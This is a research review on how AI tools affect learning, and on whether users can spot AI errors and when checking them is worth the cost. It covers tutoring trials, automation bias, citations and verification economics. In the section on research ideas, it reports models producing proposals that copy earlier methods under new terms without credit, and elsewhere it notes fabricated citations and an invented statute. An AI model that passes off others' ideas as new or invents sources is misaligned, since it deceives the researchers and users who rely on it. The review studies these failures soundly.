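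Secure assessment can show that a student has not learned something. By then the course may be nearly over, so teachers also need to know which uses of AI prevent learning.

### Practising with an open chatbot

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues. In autumn 2023, they randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school, with 839 students in total, to one of three conditions. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised problems and took an exam on the topic without help. One group practised with ordinary course materials. The second could also use GPT-4 through an interface much like ChatGPT. The third had a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

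Practice scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot than with course materials alone, and 127% higher with the tutor. On the exam, the open-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group without AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts this loss at 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. The tutor group's exam scores differed from those of the group without AI by a negligible 0.01 standard deviations.

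Students in the open-chatbot group often simply asked for the answer. They did not realise that they had learned less, so a student's own impression is a poor guide to whether the tool is helping.

The tutor's instructions prevented the loss, but the students did no better in the exam, despite doing more than twice as well in practice. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against taking this result as evidence that guarded tutoring improves unassisted work.

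This trial is weaker evidence about the effects of correct output than its fame suggests. In the open-chatbot group, GPT-4 solved only about half of the problems correctly. The tutor differed from the open chatbot in two ways, because Bastani and colleagues had also given it the right solution to each problem and notes on common mistakes. Some of the open-chatbot group's loss may therefore have come from wrong explanations, which current models would rarely give for school maths. Students often asked for answers, which suggests that skipping practice mattered too, but the trial's design can't separate the two causes.

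### Tutors built for teaching

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues tested a tutor with 194 physics students at Harvard, also in autumn 2023. In one week, half of the students attended class, where they worked through problems in groups with instructors present, while the others covered the same topic at home with a tutor built on GPT-4. The tutor was given worked solutions and took students through the material one step at a time. The two groups swapped the next week.

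The median score before a lesson was 2.75. It rose to 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the tutor, so the gain was more than twice as large with the tutor. Students typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with an hour in class. The scores come from tests taken straight after two lessons, and the researchers had designed the tutor themselves. The trial can't show whether Harvard students remembered the physics a month later, or whether less motivated students would have kept working at home.

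Two later university trials complicate the idea that a tutor must limit its help. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) describe a Berlin experiment in which 334 students read two excerpts from an economics textbook. Some had a GPT-4 tutor throughout, some could use it only after ten minutes of reading on their own, and some had only the textbook. They report that access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and that students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. However, the tutor answered from the set text, and the students had no exercise that it could do for them.

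At the Technical University of Munich, Patrick Bassner and colleagues gave introductory programming students a 90-minute exercise to complete with an AI tutor that gave hints, with ChatGPT, or without AI. Both AI groups scored higher on the exercise, but neither learned measurably more than the group without AI. Unrestricted ChatGPT did not cause the loss seen in Turkey either, though one session may be too short to show it.

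Newer trials compare AI with human tutors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and Eedi, a maths-teaching company, report on 165 students at five British secondary schools. LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted each message to the student, and a human tutor revised it until they would have been happy to send it themselves. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most two characters changed. Students tutored this way did at least as well on every measure as those who chatted with a human tutor alone. This supports using LearnLM to let one tutor help more students, though both companies have products to sell. The human supervisors corrected nearly a quarter of LearnLM's messages, so the trial can't show how it would perform unsupervised.

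*StudentBench* (2026) compared unsupervised AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for postgraduate study. It found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. The AI tutors ran on two fairly simple prompts, one for planning the lesson and one for the conversation, so better software might produce larger gains.

"Equivalent" here means that the two kinds of tutoring differed by less than 0.25 standard deviations of the students' gains. This margin is wide enough that a loss like the one in the Turkish trial, which was 0.19 standard deviations of exam scores, could count as equivalence. The results for individual AI tutors are less secure than the pooled result because the researchers tested each tutor separately without correcting for multiple tests.

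These studies mostly concern problems with right answers, but the most prominent worries are about essays. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), the most widely reported essay study, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. One would expect this of people who had not composed the sentences. The result is weak evidence of whether they could write a better or worse essay afterwards, and the sample was very small.

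*Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (2025), by Ruiqi Deng and colleagues, combined 69 experimental studies and found that students with ChatGPT performed better on average. But this doesn't settle whether they learned more, and the researchers had concerns about how the studies tested students afterwards. If students still have the chatbot during the final test, a higher score may reflect the chatbot's ability rather than their own. Judged only by their practice scores, the Turkish students would have seemed to benefit too.

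### Research ideas without credit

Researchers, like students, ask models for ideas. In a 2024 experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated research proposals from a language model as more novel than those by human researchers. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked whether some of that novelty was disguised copying.

In one study, 13 researchers in language technology were told to assume that 50 documents might be plagiarised and to look for the sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of the documents, all new proposals, using Si and colleagues' software. Another four were examples that Si's team had published, and the other ten were papers by the AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers. Each expert scored similarity to earlier work from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the whole method matches one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant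 that much of the method came from two or three papers without credit.

For every score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the supposed source's authors, who confirmed the judgement for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The share was 36% when cases where the authors could not be reached were included. With so few documents, the confirmed rate could be from about 14% to 37%. Five of the 12 were among the 14 examples that earlier teams had chosen to showcase. The other seven were among the 36 new proposals, a rate of 19%.

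One proposal described a way to estimate how sure a language model is of its answers. It matched a 2023 paper step by step but used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's weighted adjacency matrix. The paper's authors agreed that the method was theirs. Experts in the earlier study had read the same proposal without noticing the match, presumably because they were judging whether it was interesting and feasible.

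Telling experts to look for plagiarism may have made them find too much of it. In four cases the source paper's authors lowered the score by two points or more, and the 24% figure already accounts for that. A bigger limitation is that nobody checked human proposals in the same way. Researchers also reinvent or borrow methods, and it is impossible to say how much worse the model is without knowing how often they do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model by now.

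The software's built-in check searched for similar papers and had a model compare them with each proposal, but it discarded only about 1% of proposals. To test such checks, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 real papers as new proposals. Claude refused to do this. The table shows the share of these proposals that two models recognised as copied.

| Model | Given the source paper (%) | From memory (%) | After searching for similar papers (%) |
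|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8 | 1.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 32.7 | 68.5 |

The models could usually recognise a copied idea when given the source, so the hard part was finding the source. Turnitin and OpenScholar, a search tool for scientific papers, caught none of the 36 copied proposals they were tested on. These copies were also easier to detect than real ones, because each came from a single paper. A student or researcher who gets a clean result from plagiarism software therefore has very little evidence that the idea in a generated proposal is new.

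### The dispute over an enzyme system

When the earlier work is unpublished, even experts can't look up the source. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA data and found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of an enzyme that writes DNA from RNA, a partner gene, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats resembling those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists", according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

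Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work but had shared it with Claude while writing code and drafting manuscripts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which draws on the *New York Times*. Mestre feared that Anthropic had trained later models on the team's conversations.

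Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It had already acknowledged that other researchers had identified the main enzyme. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre later told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding", but he did not allege deliberate copying and said he could not prove it. He suspected instead that people had guided the search more than the word "autonomous" implies. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that he has stopped using Claude.

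The company's own documents give some support to that last point. Its technical report describes a search without human intervention, then a second phase in which the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credited the find "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude. Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

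The agents quite possibly rediscovered the system independently. They worked from DNA sequences, where anyone who looks in the right place can see the repeats, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the *Times* that many people in the field know about these systems. If so, Anthropic can fairly claim to have published the first description, but not to have been the first to notice the system. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and several biologists regard working that out as the real discovery.

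Dated drafts from Copenhagen could establish what Mestre's team knew and when. Anthropic could let an outsider inspect its training data, or rerun the search with a model trained before the team first mentioned the repeats to Claude. If that model also flagged the repeats, the team's conversations with Claude were not needed to find them. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence that the conversations were needed, because an older model might be worse at the task.

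### Separating wrong answers from skipped practice

To find out whether correct output harms learning, researchers would have to vary correctness and helpfulness separately, which the Turkish trial did not do. They could randomly assign classes to five conditions: no AI, an open chatbot, an open chatbot supplied with checked solutions, a tutor that gives only hints, and the same tutor with checked solutions. If students with the accurate open chatbot still did worse on an unaided exam than those without AI, wrong explanations could not be the reason. If only the open chatbot without checked solutions lowered scores, more accurate models would solve most of the problem.

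Each group needs about 15.7/d² students for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, or about 430 students for a loss of 0.19. A trial that assigns whole classes needs more, because students in the same class have the same teacher and tend to score alike. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' scores, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, to nearly 1,500 per group. The five groups together would need about 7,400 students in about 300 classes.

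The trial should last at least a term and repeat the exam several months later, since a tutor can raise scores on the day without improving what students remember. Students should also write essays, including one unaided at the end, and the markers should not know which group each student was in. Recording how long everyone studied would show whether AI saves time or merely replaces practice.

Language models often change before the results of a trial are published. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes one way to keep up, which is to have teachers run a series of short randomised trials. The first compares Medly, an AI tutor that gives British students feedback on written answers to science exam questions, with the revision they would otherwise do on their own. It also tests whether the effect differs for disadvantaged students, who are the least likely to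 have a private tutor.

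## Whether users can spot errors, and what checking costs

The Turkish students who practised with an open chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and people often miss errors in a chatbot's answers too. In experiments, members of the public could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them, and doctors sometimes abandoned a correct answer because a model gave a different one. Checking an answer against another source is safer but takes time. Whether it is worth the time depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and whether the check would find it.

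### Judging an answer by reading it

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 Americans could judge answers from three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers chose questions on which the model's confidence ranged from low to high, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

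AUC is the chance that a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. Participants scored about 0.6. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so those probabilities contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

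In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. People trusted long explanations more, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. These were specialist questions, and most participants knew little about the subjects.

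Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for medical answers in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer patients' questions that doctors had already answered on a website. Four doctors graded GPT-3's answers, which the researchers then sorted into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, about 100 people judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the answers from doctors on the website. In another, people guessed whether a doctor or a model had written each answer and were right about half the time.

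The 87% is less alarming than it looks, because an answer counted as low accuracy even if three of the four doctors rated it "maybe" accurate and the fourth said yes. Those doctors also knew that a model had written it. When six other doctors rated the model's and the real doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that lay readers can't rank medical answers by quality, but weaker evidence that they accept dangerous ones.

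Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (*Objection Overruled!*, 2024) asked people in Britain how confident they would feel acting on legal advice about traffic, planning and property disputes. ChatGPT-4o wrote half of the advice and British lawyers wrote the rest. Among 50 people who did not know the source, ChatGPT's advice averaged 7.23 on a nine-point scale and the lawyers' advice averaged 6.74. Another 78 people also preferred ChatGPT's advice, by a smaller margin. Ratings did not differ significantly among 50 people who were told the source. Another 110 people could tell the two kinds of advice apart better than chance, so ChatGPT's appeal does not depend on people mistaking its advice for a lawyer's.

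The half-point gap is small, and the ratings measured willingness to act on the advice, not whether it was right. One question contained an error that a lay reader can miss. The person asking cited section 5 of the "Road Traffic Offenses law", but no British statute has that name. ChatGPT repeated the name and explained what the section supposedly prohibits. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably came under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984.

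### Doctors given wrong advice

Even experts can accept a machine's advice against other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

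Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for their reasoning, and those with the faulty advice scored 73.3%. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the faulty advice. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group without AI, so the 11.6-point gap combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help, and the results can't separate the two. Even a doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would have lacked the good advice that the other group received on those three cases.

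*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment on breast X-rays, which suggests that experience only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists. The product was simulated and was not a language model, and a real tool that was wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users' trust.

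People also defer more when an output is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. If so, they are least careful with answers whose errors are unlikely to be caught any other way.

### Whether stated uncertainty helps

One remedy is for the model to state how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", then selected the cases where this wording matched the model's actual confidence. In those cases, people estimated more accurately how likely the model's answers were to be right, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, though, and someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still has to find a better one.

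In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 Americans without medical jobs eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Everyone could check the answers by opening the links in them or searching Google. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw each word shaded by how uncertain the model was about it.

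In each of the four groups, 62% to 66% of participants' final answers were correct, with no significant difference between groups. Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Scoring the steps led people to open fewer links and to search the web on about a quarter of the questions instead of a third. Models are often overconfident about their wrong answers, so scores like these can reassure people when they should be checking.

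Without any uncertainty information, participants accepted about 83% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones. Since half of the model's answers were wrong, this judgement raised accuracy from 50% to about 65%. The same judgement would harm a better model's answers. Suppose a model is right with probability *a* on yes-or-no questions, and its users keep 83% of its right answers and reject 48% of its wrong ones. Their final accuracy is

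0.83*a* + 0.48(1 − *a*)

which exceeds *a* only when *a* is below about 74%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, these users would be right only 81% of the time. People would probably trust such a model more, so the real loss should be smaller. But the calculation shows how Emanuel and Khosla could be right that human review makes a good system worse, at least when the reviewers are guessing.

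Plain warnings may work as well as detailed scores. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment suggesting that simple, permanent disclaimers could be effective. In the same experiment, marking uncertain words or withholding direct answers reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and did not consistently help them rely on correct answers.

### Whether visible citations help

Citations give the user something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which people shown sources relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones. Part of the benefit comes from opening the sources. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier work by Kim and colleagues, in which people who verified the sources were better at judging when to rely on an answer but still accepted some wrong ones.

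Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of citations with doctors, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They used Llama 4 Scout to build CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answers with citations. Each of 46 doctors first answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease without help. The doctors then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

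Their reaction depended heavily on whether a citation seemed to support CORA's answer:

| Situation | What the doctor did | No citation seemed supportive | At least one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right | Switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Chanda and colleagues think a passage that concerns the right disease and drug but doesn't establish the answer may be more dangerous than no citation at all, though the evidence for this is thin. The 35% comes from 23 decisions, so the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not randomize the citations. A more plausible wrong answer might lead a doctor both to see support in the passage and to switch.

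Doctors kept a wrong answer despite CORA's correct advice 61 times, and gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times. CORA's answers were right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by always accepting them. Doctors in the NOHARM study also left out many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions. A warning that only makes users more suspicious could therefore lead to fewer right answers, although a single harmful switch to a wrong answer may matter more than several missed improvements.

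### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an item is wrong, *L* the loss if the error passes, *d* the share of errors that a check would catch, and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, it is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking therefore pays when

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

The numbers in the table are invented to show how the rule works. A lawyer's time is valued at $300 an hour and an ordinary reader's at $20.

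| Check | Chance of error | Share caught | Loss if it passes | Value of the check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose, looked up in a reference work | 1% | 95% | $50,000 | $475 | $2 |
| Court citation, looked up to see if it exists | 1% | 99% | $10,000 | $99 | $5 |
| Court citation, read to see if it supports the claim | 5% | 80% | $5,000 | $200 | $100 |
| Background definition, looked up in a dictionary | 1% | 90% | $10 | $0.09 | $0.33 |

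The dose would be worth checking even if the model got only one in 20,000 wrong. Spending a minute checking the definition is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about $37, as it might in a contract. Reading the ruling is worthwhile at a 5% error rate. At 2%, the check would be worth only $80, less than it costs, though a lawyer's duty to the court would still require it.

A quick check is worthless if it catches no errors. Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, which took seconds but had almost no chance of exposing an error (*d* was close to zero). False alarms add to *c* because someone has to investigate each one.

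Users rarely know *p*. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer who has not tested a tool on a similar task has no basis for checking less, and that a model's performance can change while its name stays the same. Users can instead work out the error rate above which checking is worthwhile, *c*/(*d* × *L*), and judge whether *p* could plausibly be lower. For the court lookup, this threshold is about one error in 2,000 citations, and few people would expect an untested tool to be that reliable.

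Small error rates also add up over a long list. If each reference has a 1% chance of being invented, independent of the others, the chance that a list of 40 contains at least one is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

or one in three. To bring that below 5%, the rate would have to fall to about one in 780. Clustering would make a clean list more likely. Spot checks give little protection against a lone fake, since someone who looks up ten of the 40 references will miss it three times out of four.

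### What a check can find

Checking that a source exists usually takes about a minute and needs no expertise, and programs can do much of it. The safest way is to find the record and compare the title, authors and identifier together, because a false reference may still get one of them right. The software that Xu and colleagues used compared only titles, so it could pass a reference with a real title and invented authors.

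To check whether a source supports a claim, a user has to read the source. In *Cited but Not Verified*, links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of 14 models running as research agents, and most led to relevant pages. But the share of claims that passed a fact check against the cited page ranged from 24% for a small open model to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A user who clicked on the links without reading the pages would think all the stronger models were reliable.

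A user who reads the source may also find that it is poor for the purpose. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) scored citations from ten models on whether the source fitted what the user wanted, whether it was suitable to rely on, and whether the answer reported it faithfully. Up to 90% of users received at least one misleading citation. Faithful reporting and good choice of sources tended not to go together, so a user can't infer one from the other. Judging the source takes some knowledge of the field as well as time.

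Omissions are even harder to spot. Over 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so even a perfect check of every statement would have caught fewer than one in five severe errors. To find what is missing, a user needs an independent list of what the answer should cover, such as a clinical guideline, textbook chapter headings or an outline written before asking the chatbot. A specialist knows such a list from memory, but a patient usually does not and may not know that anything is missing.

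Because of these differences, people can't decide how much to check from a single error rate. An expert may still need to read a model's answers even if all the references are real. It can also be safe to search for papers with a model that sometimes makes up references, if the user will look up and read the papers anyway.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

A lawyer who checks everything an AI tool produces may save no time. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Yuvaraj argues that each gain in efficiency from AI is matched by a greater need to check its output by hand, so the net benefit to lawyers is often negligible. He explains in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) that mistakes become more damaging to clients as lawyers trust AI more, which makes checking more important. He presents this as a hypothesis, and the error rates he cites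 come from the 2024 test of legal tools described earlier.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply on the Canadian legal website Slaw, objects that the argument it answers includes no measurements of lawyers' time. It says that lawyers already check juniors' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a rough draft is faster than starting from a blank page. It adds that many litigators never read the cases they cite, so AI has exposed an existing problem. A reader responded that ordinary research does not turn up cases that never existed, and that much of the burden is finding what the AI left out.

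Only checks the lawyer would not have done anyway should count against the time a model saves. Suppose a model saves three hours on a brief with ten citations. Looking up the citations takes ten minutes, and reading the rulings at 20 minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes, which is more than the model saved. But the lawyer would also have had to read these rulings after finding them by hand. The extra work is the ten minutes of lookups plus the search for missing authorities and arguments. The paradox holds only if that search takes longer than the remaining two hours and 50 minutes.

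Checking could take that long in an unfamiliar area of law, where the lawyer would in effect have to repeat the research, but this is less likely in routine work. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) makes a similar distinction, with light checking for low-stakes tasks and heavy checking for core legal work. The time saved in the study of default judgments is evidence against a general paradox, although the reviewers in that study had all the documents in front of them.

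Automation can further reduce the work of checking. Software already looks up links and citations in bulk. For law, *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a system in which a model would write the argument and a separate program that follows fixed rules would block anything it could not verify. This works in mathematics, where a program can confirm that each step of a proof follows. The article concedes that legal questions often allow competing interpretations, so a program could confirm a deadline or a quotation more easily than it could determine which reading of a statute is better.

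Current legal checkers are still well short of that. The best system in the test by Liu and colleagues reached an F1 of 68.8%, so people still have to clear false alarms and look for errors it missed. Software can save the most time on checking whether a source exists, which was already quick. The slower checks remain, and economists expect the same pattern well beyond law. An MIT Sloan article on their work describes an economy in which AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge.

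### When someone else bears the loss

Errors often harm people other than the person who could have checked for them, but the rule assumes that the same person does the check and bears the loss. *AI Debt* (2026) describes how people who pass on unchecked output shift the work of checking to judges, teachers, reviewers and colleagues. Suppose an invented reference would cost other researchers $200 in wasted time but its author only $5 in embarrassment. If a reference has a 1% chance of being invented and a lookup costs $1, the lookup saves about $2 on average across everyone, but only five cents for the author. An author who considers only the personal loss will therefore skip a lookup that is worth doing overall, as many of the researchers in Xu and colleagues' survey do.

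Penalties can correct this by making the author or lawyer bear more of the loss. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because sanctions and malpractice claims have made skipping the check more expensive than doing it. This is probably true of most lawyers, but courts keep finding some who don't check.

Penalties do much less for people who ask about their own illness or eviction. They already bear the whole loss and have every reason to check, but often don't know how. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts on Reddit, a discussion website, by people who had used AI for legal problems. A minority described comparing several models or asking other users before acting. Most did not mention checking, though they may have done so. Comparing models can expose an invented case, but not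 a mistake about the law that all the models share. For these users, *L* is already high enough, and a check that takes less time or money, or catches more errors, would help more.
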